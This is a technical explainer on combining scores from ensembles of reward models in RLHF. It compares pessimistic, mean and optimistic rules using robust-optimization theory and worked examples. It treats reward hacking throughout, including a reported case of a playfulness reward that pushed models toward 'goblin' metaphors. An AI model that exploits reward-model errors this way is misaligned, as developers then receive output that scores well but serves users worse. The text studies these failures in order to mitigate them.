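# Optimistic and pessimistic use of reward-model ensembles, and their effect on reward hacking

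## What has to be decided when several reward models disagree?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt by predicting how good people would judge it to be. AI developers use reward models in place of human judges because training a language model takes far more judgements than people can supply. Some developers train an ensemble, a set of K reward models that serve the same purpose but differ in random seed, training data or pretraining. The members often give the same response different scores, so developers need a rule for combining those scores into one. When the reward is uncertain, a pessimistic rule lowers the response's score and an optimistic rule raises it. Researchers have mostly studied pessimistic rules as a defence against reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting the scorer's errors. Optimistic rules come from work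 on exploration, where a system tries uncertain options to learn about them.

### How comparisons become scores

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks the better one. RLHF uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

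To get from these choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

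A gap of zero gives even odds. A gap of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of four points gives it 98%.

Training infers scores from recorded preferences. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. For each recorded comparison, they compute the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other response. The loss is large when the network scores y⁻ above y⁺, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

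The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't fix a zero point. Adding seven to every score for one prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model, but it matters a good deal when someone compares the raw scores of different models.

### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before optimization. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

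$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty: the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the well-known solution:

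$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Suppose two responses differ by four points, and the reference policy produces the lower-scoring one 100 times as often. With β = 4, the higher-scoring response becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other, but stays rare. With β = 1, the factor is about 55, and the two probabilities are within a factor of two of each other. With β = 0.5, the factor is nearly 3,000, and the policy produces the higher-scoring response about 30 times as often as the other. The effect is the same whether the four-point gap reflects a difference in quality or a scoring mistake.

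Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model that requires no further training of the policy. The system samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. This too moves the output away from the reference policy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compute the KL distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, which later theoretical work treats as an upper bound. The distance grows slowly with n. Their largest sample, 12,500 responses per prompt, gives only about 8.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

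### Reward hacking

The true reward is the quality that the reward model should measure. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, means raising the reward model's score by exploiting its errors while the true reward stagnates or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the score and the true reward rise together early in training, but stronger optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data. The score for these outputs comes to depend on superficial features, such as length, that merely correlated with the true reward.

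OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of a pattern typical of reward hacking, in which a reward for playfulness came to favour particular words that went along with it. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI had been offering users a "Nerdy" personality and had trained for it with a reward for that playful style. When staff compared outputs for the same problem, they found that this reward tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without the setting. OpenAI then removed the reward. The case is mild,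 and OpenAI writes of a "reward signal" rather than reward hacking and published no measure of lost quality.

### Where reward models part ways

A second reward model would have caught the goblins only if it had made a different mistake. Whether reward models make different mistakes depends a lot on which cases one examines.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models scored the human favourite higher 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the 25 were about equally accurate. Yet when two of them scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top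 score to the same one only 40% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed, and 57% if they shared one.

The drop alone does not prove that unusual responses caused it, since 16 summaries will include some near-ties on which any two judges would disagree. A second measurement gives stronger evidence that they did. Eisenstein and colleagues took five responses per prompt at intervals during RLHF and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, even though the number of responses stayed at five, and it fell most where the KL penalty was weak and the policy could move furthest from its starting point.

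Reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree because many different scoring functions fit those comparisons about equally well. The comparisons constrain score differences only between responses like the ones people compared. On other responses, a reward model extrapolates, and the result depends on its initial weights, the order of the training examples, and what the network learned in pretraining.

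Even on familiar responses, it is safer to expect reward models to produce similar rankings than identical scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then had them score one plain factual answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely. They point to small preference datasets and the randomness of short training runs as causes. Some of the spread may also come from each model's arbitrary zero point, which can shift all of its scores without changing how it ranks responses.

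### Missing data and divided opinions

Disagreement among reward models is different from disagreement among people. Coste and colleagues report that human annotators usually agree 60 to 75% of the time. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer the longer of two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a gap of about 0.85 points, and with enough data all five members of an ensemble would learn that gap. The reward models would then agree perfectly even though people remain split. Statisticians call the uncertainty from such a split aleatoric, and more labels of the same sort do not remove it.

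Epistemic uncertainty, the kind an ensemble can detect, comes from a lack of data, and more feedback could remove it. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring this uncertainty, uses the mean of an ensemble's scores as the reward estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that a single reward model with one output provides no such measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among models and the remaining uncertainty by variation among annotators.

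*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns against treating the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as absolute, because changing what the model takes into account can turn one into the other. If the 30 dissenters in the example all turn out to be doctors, a reward model with information about its annotators could learn to predict votes that had looked like noise. It also becomes less obvious whose judgement the true reward should represent, which Liu and colleagues list among the field's open questions.

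Collecting more feedback may not resolve the disagreement if it is the wrong kind of feedback. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much data is collected from the usual source, and only data from a different source can reduce it. This is likely to apply to reward models. Ten thousand extra comparisons between ordinary answers may leave the scores of a strange answer as scattered as before, while a few human judgements of the strange answer itself could bring them much closer together.

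### Three responses, five reward models

In an invented example, five reward models score three responses to the same prompt. Response A is ordinary and good. Response B is unusual, and one model gives it a very high score while the other four give it low ones. Response C is full of padding, and every model gives it a high score. The mean rule scores a response by the average of its five scores, the min rule by the lowest, and the max rule by the highest.

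| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Min | Mean | Max | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary, good) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B (unusual) | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.0 | −1 or 4 |
| C (padded) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

B's true reward could be −1, if model 1's score is an error and B is a bad response, or 4, if model 1's score reflects a strength that the other four scores miss.

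Rows like these occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues give two examples of bad replies. One was off-topic, and one reward model wrongly gave it a positive score, an error that the rest of the ensemble could dampen. The other was long-winded and failed to answer the question, yet every member scored it positively. Neither example corresponds to the more favorable version of B.

With only A and B to choose from, the min rule picks A, by 0.9 to 0.1. The max rule picks B, by 5.0 to 1.1, and so does the mean rule, by 1.2 to 1.0, so averaging does not protect against a single sufficiently extreme score. Picking A over B gains two points of true reward if B is an error but loses three if B is a discovery.

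When C is added, the min and mean rules both switch to it, with scores of 1.4 and 1.5 respectively. C is worth 0, while A, which was also available, is worth 1. The max rule still picks B.

The table is based on the assumption that the five models share a zero point, but Bradley-Terry training does not set one. Model 1 would fit the comparisons just as well if all its scores were five points lower, at −4.0 for A, 0.0 for B and −3.5 for C. The min rule would then pick B and the max rule would pick C, while the mean rule's ranking would stay the same. The lowest and highest scores in an ensemble therefore mean very little unless training includes a step to address this. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

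Even with the scales in order, the five scores aren't enough to decide whether to choose B. The decision also depends on whether the choice will recur and whether anyone will check B. If the choice comes up only once and nobody will learn how it went, B has a higher expected true reward than A only if the chance of a discovery is above 40%. Now suppose the same choice comes up 100 times and a person correctly judges B after its first use. A mistake then loses two points once, while a discovery gains three extra points every time, so a chance of under 1% is enough to make B worth trying.

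Checking B does not expose the problem with C. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.07 for both C, the padded answer, and A, the good one, so a rule based on disagreement cannot tell them apart. Even the max rule avoids C only because B scores 5.0; without B, it too would return C. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot identify an error that all members share without further assumptions about the errors. The evidence against C has to come from outside the ensemble, for instance from a person who reads the answer and notices that most of it is padding.

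## What do worst-case and best-case mean in robust optimization?

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematics for making decisions that depend on unknown quantities. For example, a power company fixes its output hours before it knows the demand, and an engineer designs a bridge before knowing the heaviest load it will carry. Robust optimization replaces the unknown quantity with a set of possible values and looks for the decision that does best in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, credits this formulation to a 1973 paper by Allen Soyster.

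The set of possible values is the uncertainty set, U. Bomze and Gabl (2022), in *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, describe it as all the realizations that the decision maker needs to take into account. It carries no probabilities: a value is either in the set or out of it. Write f(x, u) for the reward from decision x when the unknown quantity turns out to be u. The worst-case problem is

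$$\max_x \; \min_{u \in U} \; f(x,u)$$

and the best-case problem replaces the minimum with a second maximum:

$$\max_x \; \max_{u \in U} \; f(x,u)$$

In the earlier example, the ordinary response A has a true reward of 1, and the unusual response B has a true reward of either −1 or 4. U therefore has two elements, one for each possible reward of B. The worst-case problem compares 1 with −1, so its solution is A, while the best-case problem compares 1 with 4, so its solution is B. Both problems use the same information and differ only in which element of U sets B's reward.

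If the truth lies in U, the worst-case answer guarantees a reward of at least 1, whereas the best-case answer, B, comes only with an upper limit of 4. The worst-case guarantee no longer holds if the truth lies outside U. For example, if U consists of the five reward models' scores, it leaves out the true reward of the padded response C, which all five models overrated. Fixing this requires enlarging U, because being more pessimistic within U doesn't help.

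### Between the worst and the best

The worst-case criterion goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s proposed ranking decisions by their worst outcomes. Decision theorists call this the maximin rule. Its opposite, maximax, ranks decisions by their best outcomes. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mixture of the two:

$$H_\alpha(x) = \alpha \max_{u \in U} f(x,u) + (1-\alpha) \min_{u \in U} f(x,u)$$

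The weight α ranges from 0 (Wald's rule) to 1 (maximax). Response A scores 1 at every α and response B scores 5α − 1, so B scores higher when α exceeds 0.4.

That threshold matches the 40% chance of a discovery above which B has the higher expected reward. The two numbers agree only because there are two scenarios. α describes the decision maker's attitude, not how likely a discovery is. If U held 100 equally likely scenarios, with B worth 4 in one of them and −1 in the other 99, B's expected reward would be −0.95. Hurwicz's rule would still select B at any α above 0.4, because the formula uses only the best and worst rewards.

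Looking only at the worst case also discards information. In a routing example from Bomze and Gabl, three plans each take at most 4 units of time, so a strict pessimist has no reason to prefer one to another. But their best-case times are 3, 2 and 1 units, so a traveller could use these to break the tie and still be guaranteed to take at most 4 units.

### Adding optimism to a robust problem

People often complain that robust optimization is too cautious. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* attributes this to its equal treatment of every value in the set and its exclusive focus on the worst one. Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning*, respond by splitting the uncertainty into a pessimistic part and an optimistic part. They work with costs, so lower is better and the worst case is the highest cost:

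$$\min_{w,\,\delta^O} \; \max_{\delta^P} \; f(w,\; X + \delta^O + \delta^P)$$

Here w is the decision and X is the best guess at the uncertain data. An imagined opponent picks the disturbance δᴾ to raise the cost, while the decision maker picks the disturbance δᴼ to lower it. Each disturbance must stay within its own set, and the sizes of the two sets determine how pessimistic and how optimistic the problem is. The formulation treats constraints the same way as the cost.

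When the cost is linear in the decision, the disturbances drop out and leave

$$\min_w \; w^\top X + z^P g^P(w) - z^O g^O(w)$$

where zᴾ and zᴼ are the sizes of the sets, and the functions gᴾ and gᴼ depend on their shapes. Both functions are convex, meaning roughly that their graphs are bowl-shaped. So pessimism adds a bowl to the cost and optimism subtracts one. This matters for computation. A sum of bowls is still a bowl, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the bottom. Subtracting a bowl can leave several separate valleys, and the algorithm may settle in the wrong one.

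As a one-variable example, suppose the loss is w² + wδ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. In the worst case, δ takes whichever sign increases the loss, so the loss is w² + |w| and the best decision is w = 0. In the best case, the loss is w² − |w|, which has two minima, at w = ½ and w = −½, each with a loss of −¼. The first requires δ = −1 and the second requires δ = +1, so only one of them can be achieved for any given δ. If δ is actually 0, either decision has a loss of ¼, and if δ is at the unfavourable extreme, the loss is ¾. The worst-case decision, w = 0, has a loss of 0 for every δ.

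Norton and colleagues address the computational problem by first solving the purely pessimistic version, then alternating between updating the optimistic disturbance and updating the decision. In their linear tests, this converged after about four or five rounds on average, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution overall. They also show that several penalties statisticians already used to push unneeded coefficients to zero are equivalent to such a mix of optimism and pessimism.

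### Reasons for optimism, and whether they apply to rewards

Their main reason for optimism is that decision makers often have resources for countering bad outcomes, whereas the standard robust model assumes they cannot intervene. Suppose a factory's plan has to survive unfavourable changes in its ten most damaging inputs, but the factory has enough money to hold any two of them at their expected values. It then makes sense to spend the money on the two that would do the most damage and plan for unfavourable changes in only the other eight.

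Norton and colleagues also tested what happens when the resources don't work as planned. They used a standard test problem with 353 variables and a random one with 250, and ran 1,000 simulations of each solution to see how often it broke at least one constraint. The test was harsh because the simulations drew every disturbance at its maximum size in one direction or the other. When the resources fully cancelled the disturbances they targeted, the optimistic plans had substantially lower costs without breaking constraints more often. Some plans still did well when a quarter or half of the targeted variation remained, but when three quarters or all of it remained, the optimistic plans broke constraints with high probability.

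For a language model, the closest equivalent to such a resource is a reviewer who reads responses before users see them. If the reviewer catches every bad version of B and substitutes A, choosing B yields 4 in the favourable scenario and 1 in the unfavourable one, so it is never worse than choosing A. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad responses, B averages 0 in the unfavourable scenario, and a pessimist should go back to A. A reward model alone does not provide such a resource, because it scores B but does nothing about the consequences of choosing it.

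Their other reason concerns outliers, data points so far from the rest that they are probably mistakes. A few outliers will pull a fitted line towards them. An optimistic fit ignores the largest errors, on the assumption that the data are better than they look, and Norton and colleagues show that this reproduces the well-known method of least trimmed squares. A pessimistic method can also leave out the largest errors. *DORO* (2021) starts from training that concentrates on the examples a model handles worst. Some of those examples are likely to be corrupted, so the method sets aside the hardest fraction of the data and guards against the worst case in the rest.

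This argument for discounting outliers applies reasonably well to training a reward model, where some of the recorded preferences are surely misclicks or careless judgements, but it applies badly to the scores themselves. Ignoring outliers is optimistic in the regression case because the outliers there are unfavourable. Response B's outlier is its one very high score, and ignoring it cuts B's average from 1.2 to 0.25 and leaves A ahead. The argument that Norton and colleagues use to support optimism therefore supports caution when applied to these scores.

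### When the uncertain thing is a distribution

Often a decision maker knows that an outcome is random but doesn't know the odds. Distributionally robust optimization handles this by considering a set of candidate probability distributions. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this an "ambiguity set" to distinguish it from an uncertainty set of values. They note that people often picture both robust and distributionally robust problems as a game against nature, a fictional opponent who moves after the decision maker and picks the most damaging possibility.

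The best-case version is much newer. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, call it distributionally optimistic optimization, and they study it side by side with the pessimistic kind. Their starting point is the ordinary way of using data, which they call the sample average approximation, or SAA: take n recorded outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ and choose the decision with the highest average reward on them. They then let nature change the weight qᵢ on each recorded outcome, at a price. The pessimistic problem is

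$$\max_x \; \min_Q \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i f(x,Y_i) + \frac{1}{\delta} H(Q \,|\, P_n), \qquad \delta > 0$$

where H measures how far the new weights Q are from the original weights Pₙ. The optimistic problem has the same formula with a maximum over Q and a negative δ, so nature now helps the decision maker but still pays for departing from the data. The closer δ is to zero, the more expensive the reweighting. (If KL divergence measures the departure, the inner problem has a closed-form solution, an exponential average that also applies to reward-model ensembles.)

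For small δ, and with the penalty that Gotoh and colleagues use in their experiments, the inner problem comes to approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[f(x,Y)] - \frac{\delta}{2} \mathrm{Var}_{P_n}[f(x,Y)]$$

Pessimistic optimization penalizes variance in the reward, while optimistic optimization adds a bonus for it. At δ = 0 neither applies, and the solution is the ordinary one. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, if the reward is smooth enough, the best decision changes smoothly as δ passes through zero. Pessimistic and optimistic decisions therefore belong to one family, and a small step towards optimism moves the decision in exactly the opposite direction from a small step towards pessimism.

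### Beating the ordinary solution

This smoothness has a surprising consequence. On the recorded data, nothing can beat the ordinary solution, because it maximizes the average there. New data are another matter. Let μ(δ) be the expected reward on new data, averaged over all the datasets that the decision maker might have collected. Near zero it behaves like

$$\mu(\delta) \approx \mu(0) + \frac{\rho}{n}\,\delta - \frac{c}{2}\,\delta^2, \qquad c > 0$$

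where ρ and c depend on the problem. Unless ρ happens to be exactly zero, this curve slopes up or down at δ = 0, so a small step in one direction improves on the ordinary solution. If ρ is positive, the step should be pessimistic. If it's negative, the step should be optimistic. The best step has size ρ/(cn) and gains ρ²/(2cn²).

Much of ρ comes from variation in the decision between datasets. A decision based on 30 data points would have been different with another 30, and when the reward curves downwards around the ideal decision, this variation lowers the average reward. Gotoh and colleagues show that, with a single decision variable and a quadratic reward, pessimism helps if it reduces the variation, and optimism helps if pessimism would increase it.

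They illustrate the result with a shop that buys units at 9, sells them at 10, and throws away whatever it doesn't sell. Each sale earns 1 and each unsold unit loses 9, so the shop should order an amount that demand will exceed 90% of the time. In the simulation, demand is above 250 units 90% of the time, by 10 units on average, and below 250 the other 10% of the time, by 60 on average. The ideal order is therefore 250, but the shop has only 30 past demand figures from which to estimate it.

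Across 5,000 simulated datasets, the ordinary solution earned 189 on average. No pessimistic solution beat that, but an optimistic one with δ = −0.0013 earned 193. Both figures probably include some simulation error, since even the ideal order of 250 earns only about 191 on average. The gap of four is therefore more informative than the levels. Low demands are scattered far below 250 and high demands cluster just above it, so a shop with 30 records is much more likely to order far too little than far too much. Optimism about demand helps by raising the order. With other prices or another pattern of demand, a pessimistic solution could have earned more.

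The reward in this example has a kink where the order equals the demand, so it violates the theorem's smoothness assumptions. The predictions still held, which is mild evidence that the result applies beyond the cases the proof covers.

A bigger difficulty is that ρ depends on the true distribution, which the shop doesn't know. Gotoh and colleagues tried to estimate the best δ with the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data to imitate new data. The estimate had the right sign 88% of the time with 30 records, but only 49% of the time with 15, about what chance would give. The theorem shows that the family contains a better decision, but not that a shop can find it.

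The advantage also fades quickly as data accumulate. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that with very large samples, no method in a broad class improves on the ordinary solution, provided that its adjustment shrinks to zero as the data grow. Lam compares regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible decision, and multiplies it by the sample size n so that it doesn't vanish in the limit. Any adjustment then adds bias and variability to the limiting regret, or at best leaves it unchanged, so nobody who dislikes both large and erratic losses would prefer the adjusted method. The two results are compatible because regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the advantage that Gotoh and colleagues found shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and so still vanishes after being multiplied by n.

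### The price in sensitivity

The optimistic shop's extra four points came with a large increase in the variance of its earnings. In *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) show how to measure what the shop gave up. For a fixed decision, they measure how fast the expected result worsens as the probabilities begin to shift in the most damaging direction. A decision with high sensitivity can look excellent under the estimated model and do badly if the model is slightly wrong.

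Suppose response B is equally likely to be worth −1 or 4, for an expected reward of 1.5. If the true chance of a discovery (the outcome worth 4) is 40% instead of 50%, the expected reward drops to 1.0. Response A is worth 1 either way, so the same error doesn't change its expected reward. Sensitivity to such errors is high when outcomes are spread out, because a small shift in probability then changes the expected reward a lot. For the penalties in the optimistic and pessimistic problems above, this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the reward on the recorded data.

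An optimist gets a bonus for variance, so the optimist's decision has more of it. The sensitivity result follows almost directly. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, near δ = 0, optimistic solutions are always more sensitive to model error than the ordinary solution, and pessimistic solutions are always less sensitive. This holds whatever the sign of ρ, so optimism adds sensitivity even where it earns more on average, as in the shop. Since the gain is of order 1/n², it is often too small to justify the added sensitivity. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) describes this sensitivity as undermining the goal of robustness.

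A pessimistic method does not necessarily protect against the errors that matter. *Worst-Case Sensitivity* warns that a decision that is robust under one kind of ambiguity set can be less robust than the ordinary solution under another. One popular set, which caps how much extra weight any outcome can receive, controls the spread on the low-cost side of the cost distribution and may lengthen the tail of large losses.

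The shop example is a poor guide to how reward models will behave. The shop knows its reward formula exactly and is unsure only about demand, and its 30 records come from the same distribution as its future customers. With a reward model, the formula itself is uncertain, especially for responses unlike those in the training data. The theorem also concerns small steps away from the ordinary solution, and taking the highest score in an ensemble is a bigger step than that. The sensitivity result does seem likely to apply to reward models, because a bonus for spread favors decisions whose value depends on the model being right.

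### What it means for nature to cooperate

Gotoh and colleagues write that in the optimistic problem, "nature works together with the decision maker". Read literally, this means the probabilities adjust to favour whatever the decision maker has chosen. If the shop orders more, customers turn up to buy it. In the one-variable example, δ becomes −1 when w is ½ and +1 when w is −½.

The pessimistic problem also makes a false assumption, that nature is hostile, but its guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption. If the truth lies anywhere in U, response A earns at least 1, whereas B earns 4 only if the favourable scenario is the real one. But a pessimist also passes up B even when B would earn 4. Offline learning methods that act on a lower confidence bound accept this kind of loss in return for a floor on reward.

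When a reward model's error is fixed, nothing makes the favourable scenario come true. Suppose that four reward models are right about B and that model 1's score of 5.0 is a mistake. B is then worth −1, however often the policy produces it and however much weight the training objective puts on model 1. The favourable scenario was in U only because one network extrapolated oddly. A reviewer can remove some of the bad responses, and feedback can reveal that B is bad in time to stop the policy from producing it. Both limit the harm from mistakenly favouring B without changing what B is worth.

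## What do the two rules compute when applied to a reward-model ensemble?

The RLHF objective uses one reward per response, but an ensemble supplies K, so a single number, the effective reward, must replace them. Hahami and colleagues treat the reward of a response as a random quantity r with distribution p. For an ensemble, the simplest choice of p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. They then derive a pessimistic and an optimistic formula for the effective reward. The mean, min and max rules are limits of these two formulas.

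### Two formulas

The pessimistic formula comes from distributionally robust optimization. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p:

$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

The adversary's best choice is Q*(r) ∝ p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards the low scores. Inserting Q* into the KL term produces −E_Q[r], which cancels the expected reward, and what remains is

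$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Response B, the unusual one in the running example, has scores of 5.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 1, the adversary cuts the weight on the score of 5.0 from 20% to 0.2%, and the weighted average falls from 1.2 to 0.248. Adding the penalty of 0.217 for changing the weights gives an effective reward of about 0.46.

For the optimistic formula, Hahami and colleagues use control as inference, an approach that turns the choice of an action into a question about probabilities. It introduces an imaginary event, "success", which has probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r. (They first shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero, which keeps this probability at or below 1.) Since r is uncertain, the probability that response y succeeds is the average of exp(r/β) over p. Bayes' rule then gives the probability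 that the response was y, given that it succeeded:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The best policy for a known reward has the same form with exp(r/β) in place of the average. Matching the two gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

We get the same result if we replace the adversary with a helper that raises the expected reward under the same penalty. For response B, the helper increases the weight on 5.0 from 20% to 97%. This raises the average to 4.84, and subtracting the penalty of 1.42 gives an effective reward of about 3.42.

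Both formulas leave the ordinary response A at about 1.0 and the padded response C at about 1.5, because the five scores for each nearly agree. The table below shows the best policies at β = 1 if the reference policy produces all three responses equally often. The last two columns give each policy's average true reward if B is a mistake worth −1 and if B is a discovery worth 4.

| Effective reward | A | B | C | If B is a mistake | If B is a discovery |
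|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 31% | 18% | 51% | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| Mean | 26% | 32% | 43% | −0.06 | 1.52 |
| Optimistic | 7% | 81% | 12% | −0.74 | 3.31 |

### The mean, min and max rules as limits

As β grows, changing p becomes too expensive for the adversary or the helper, and both formulas approach the mean. As β shrinks, the exponentials magnify the differences between scores until a single score dominates the average. The pessimistic value then approaches the lowest score, as Hahami and colleagues show, and the same argument with the signs reversed takes the optimistic value to the highest. For response B:

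| β | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.20 (mean) | 1.20 (mean) |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 3.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 4.84 |
| Near zero | 0.10 (min) | 5.00 (max) |

The optimistic value is at most β log K below the highest score. With five models and β = 1, that margin is 1.61, so one score of 5.0 guarantees an effective reward of at least 3.39, however low the other four scores are. Those four scores can reduce the response's weight in the policy by at most a factor of five, compared with using the highest-scoring model alone.

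In these formulas, β weights both the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference policy and the penalty for moving the reward distribution away from p. Hahami and colleagues use one number for both for simplicity, and they note that the two weights can differ. There is no obvious reason for them to be equal. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further also gets a stronger adversary or a stronger helper, even if the reward models have not become less reliable. The min rule, as developers use it with an ordinary KL penalty, sets the adversary's weight to zero and leaves the policy's weight unchanged.

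### Variance penalties

Many developers use a simpler pessimistic rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It follows from expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β:

$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} \pm \cdots$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of r, κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the plus signs belong to the optimistic formula. If p is Gaussian, every term after the variance term is zero, and the effective reward is exactly μ + σ²/(2β) or μ − σ²/(2β). Coste and colleagues had earlier proposed the rule μ − λσ² with λ as a free setting, so the pessimistic Gaussian formula is their rule with λ = 1/(2β). Their best setting for best-of-n was λ = 0.5, which matches β = 1, but best-of-n has no β, so the match isn't evidence for this value of λ. Some of their reinforcement learning runs used β = 0.01, which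 would make λ = 50 and response B's effective reward about −180.

B's scores are far from Gaussian, with a variance of 3.62. At β = 1, the shortcut gives an optimistic value of 3.01, against an exact 3.42, and a pessimistic value of −0.61, against an exact 0.46. The variance penalty therefore puts the pessimistic value below the lowest of the five scores, which is 0.1. Including the κ₃ term helps little, because it raises the pessimistic value to 1.10, which is too high.

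Hahami and colleagues point out this problem for an ensemble of ten and say that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate anything beyond the variance, and even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They also divide by K − 1 instead of K when estimating the variance, which lowers B further, to −1.06.

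A value below every score could be right, since five models are a small sample and the true reward of B may well be −1. The variance penalty is harder to defend because it can lower a response's value when one model scores that response higher. Suppose a response B′ has the same scores as B, except that model 1 gives it 0.25 instead of 5.0. No model scores B′ higher than B, yet the variance penalty ranks B′ higher, giving it about 0.24 and B −0.61. The exact pessimistic formula also gives B′ about 0.24 but gives B 0.46.

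This happens because, when λ = 1/(2β), raising a score that is already more than β above the mean increases the penalty by more than it increases the mean. The variance penalty therefore lets the adversary use negative weights. For B, it gives model 1 a weight of −56%, so raising that model's score lowers the response's overall score. Similarly, with a variance bonus, a response's overall score can rise when a model that already scores it low lowers its score further.

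Economists have long known about this defect, because investors use the same formula to trade expected return against risk. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that replacing the variance with the standard deviation does not fix it. The defect therefore also affects one of the rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, the mean minus the standard deviation, which gives B about −0.70. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) describes a repair from 2009 that forbids negative weights. For response B at β = 1, this amounts to capping model 1's score at 1.5 before applying the penalty, which gives 0.37, close to the exact 0.46. Under the repaired rule, a higher score never lowers the result, but differences above the cap have no effect, so B gets the same result whether model 1 gives it a 2 or a 5.

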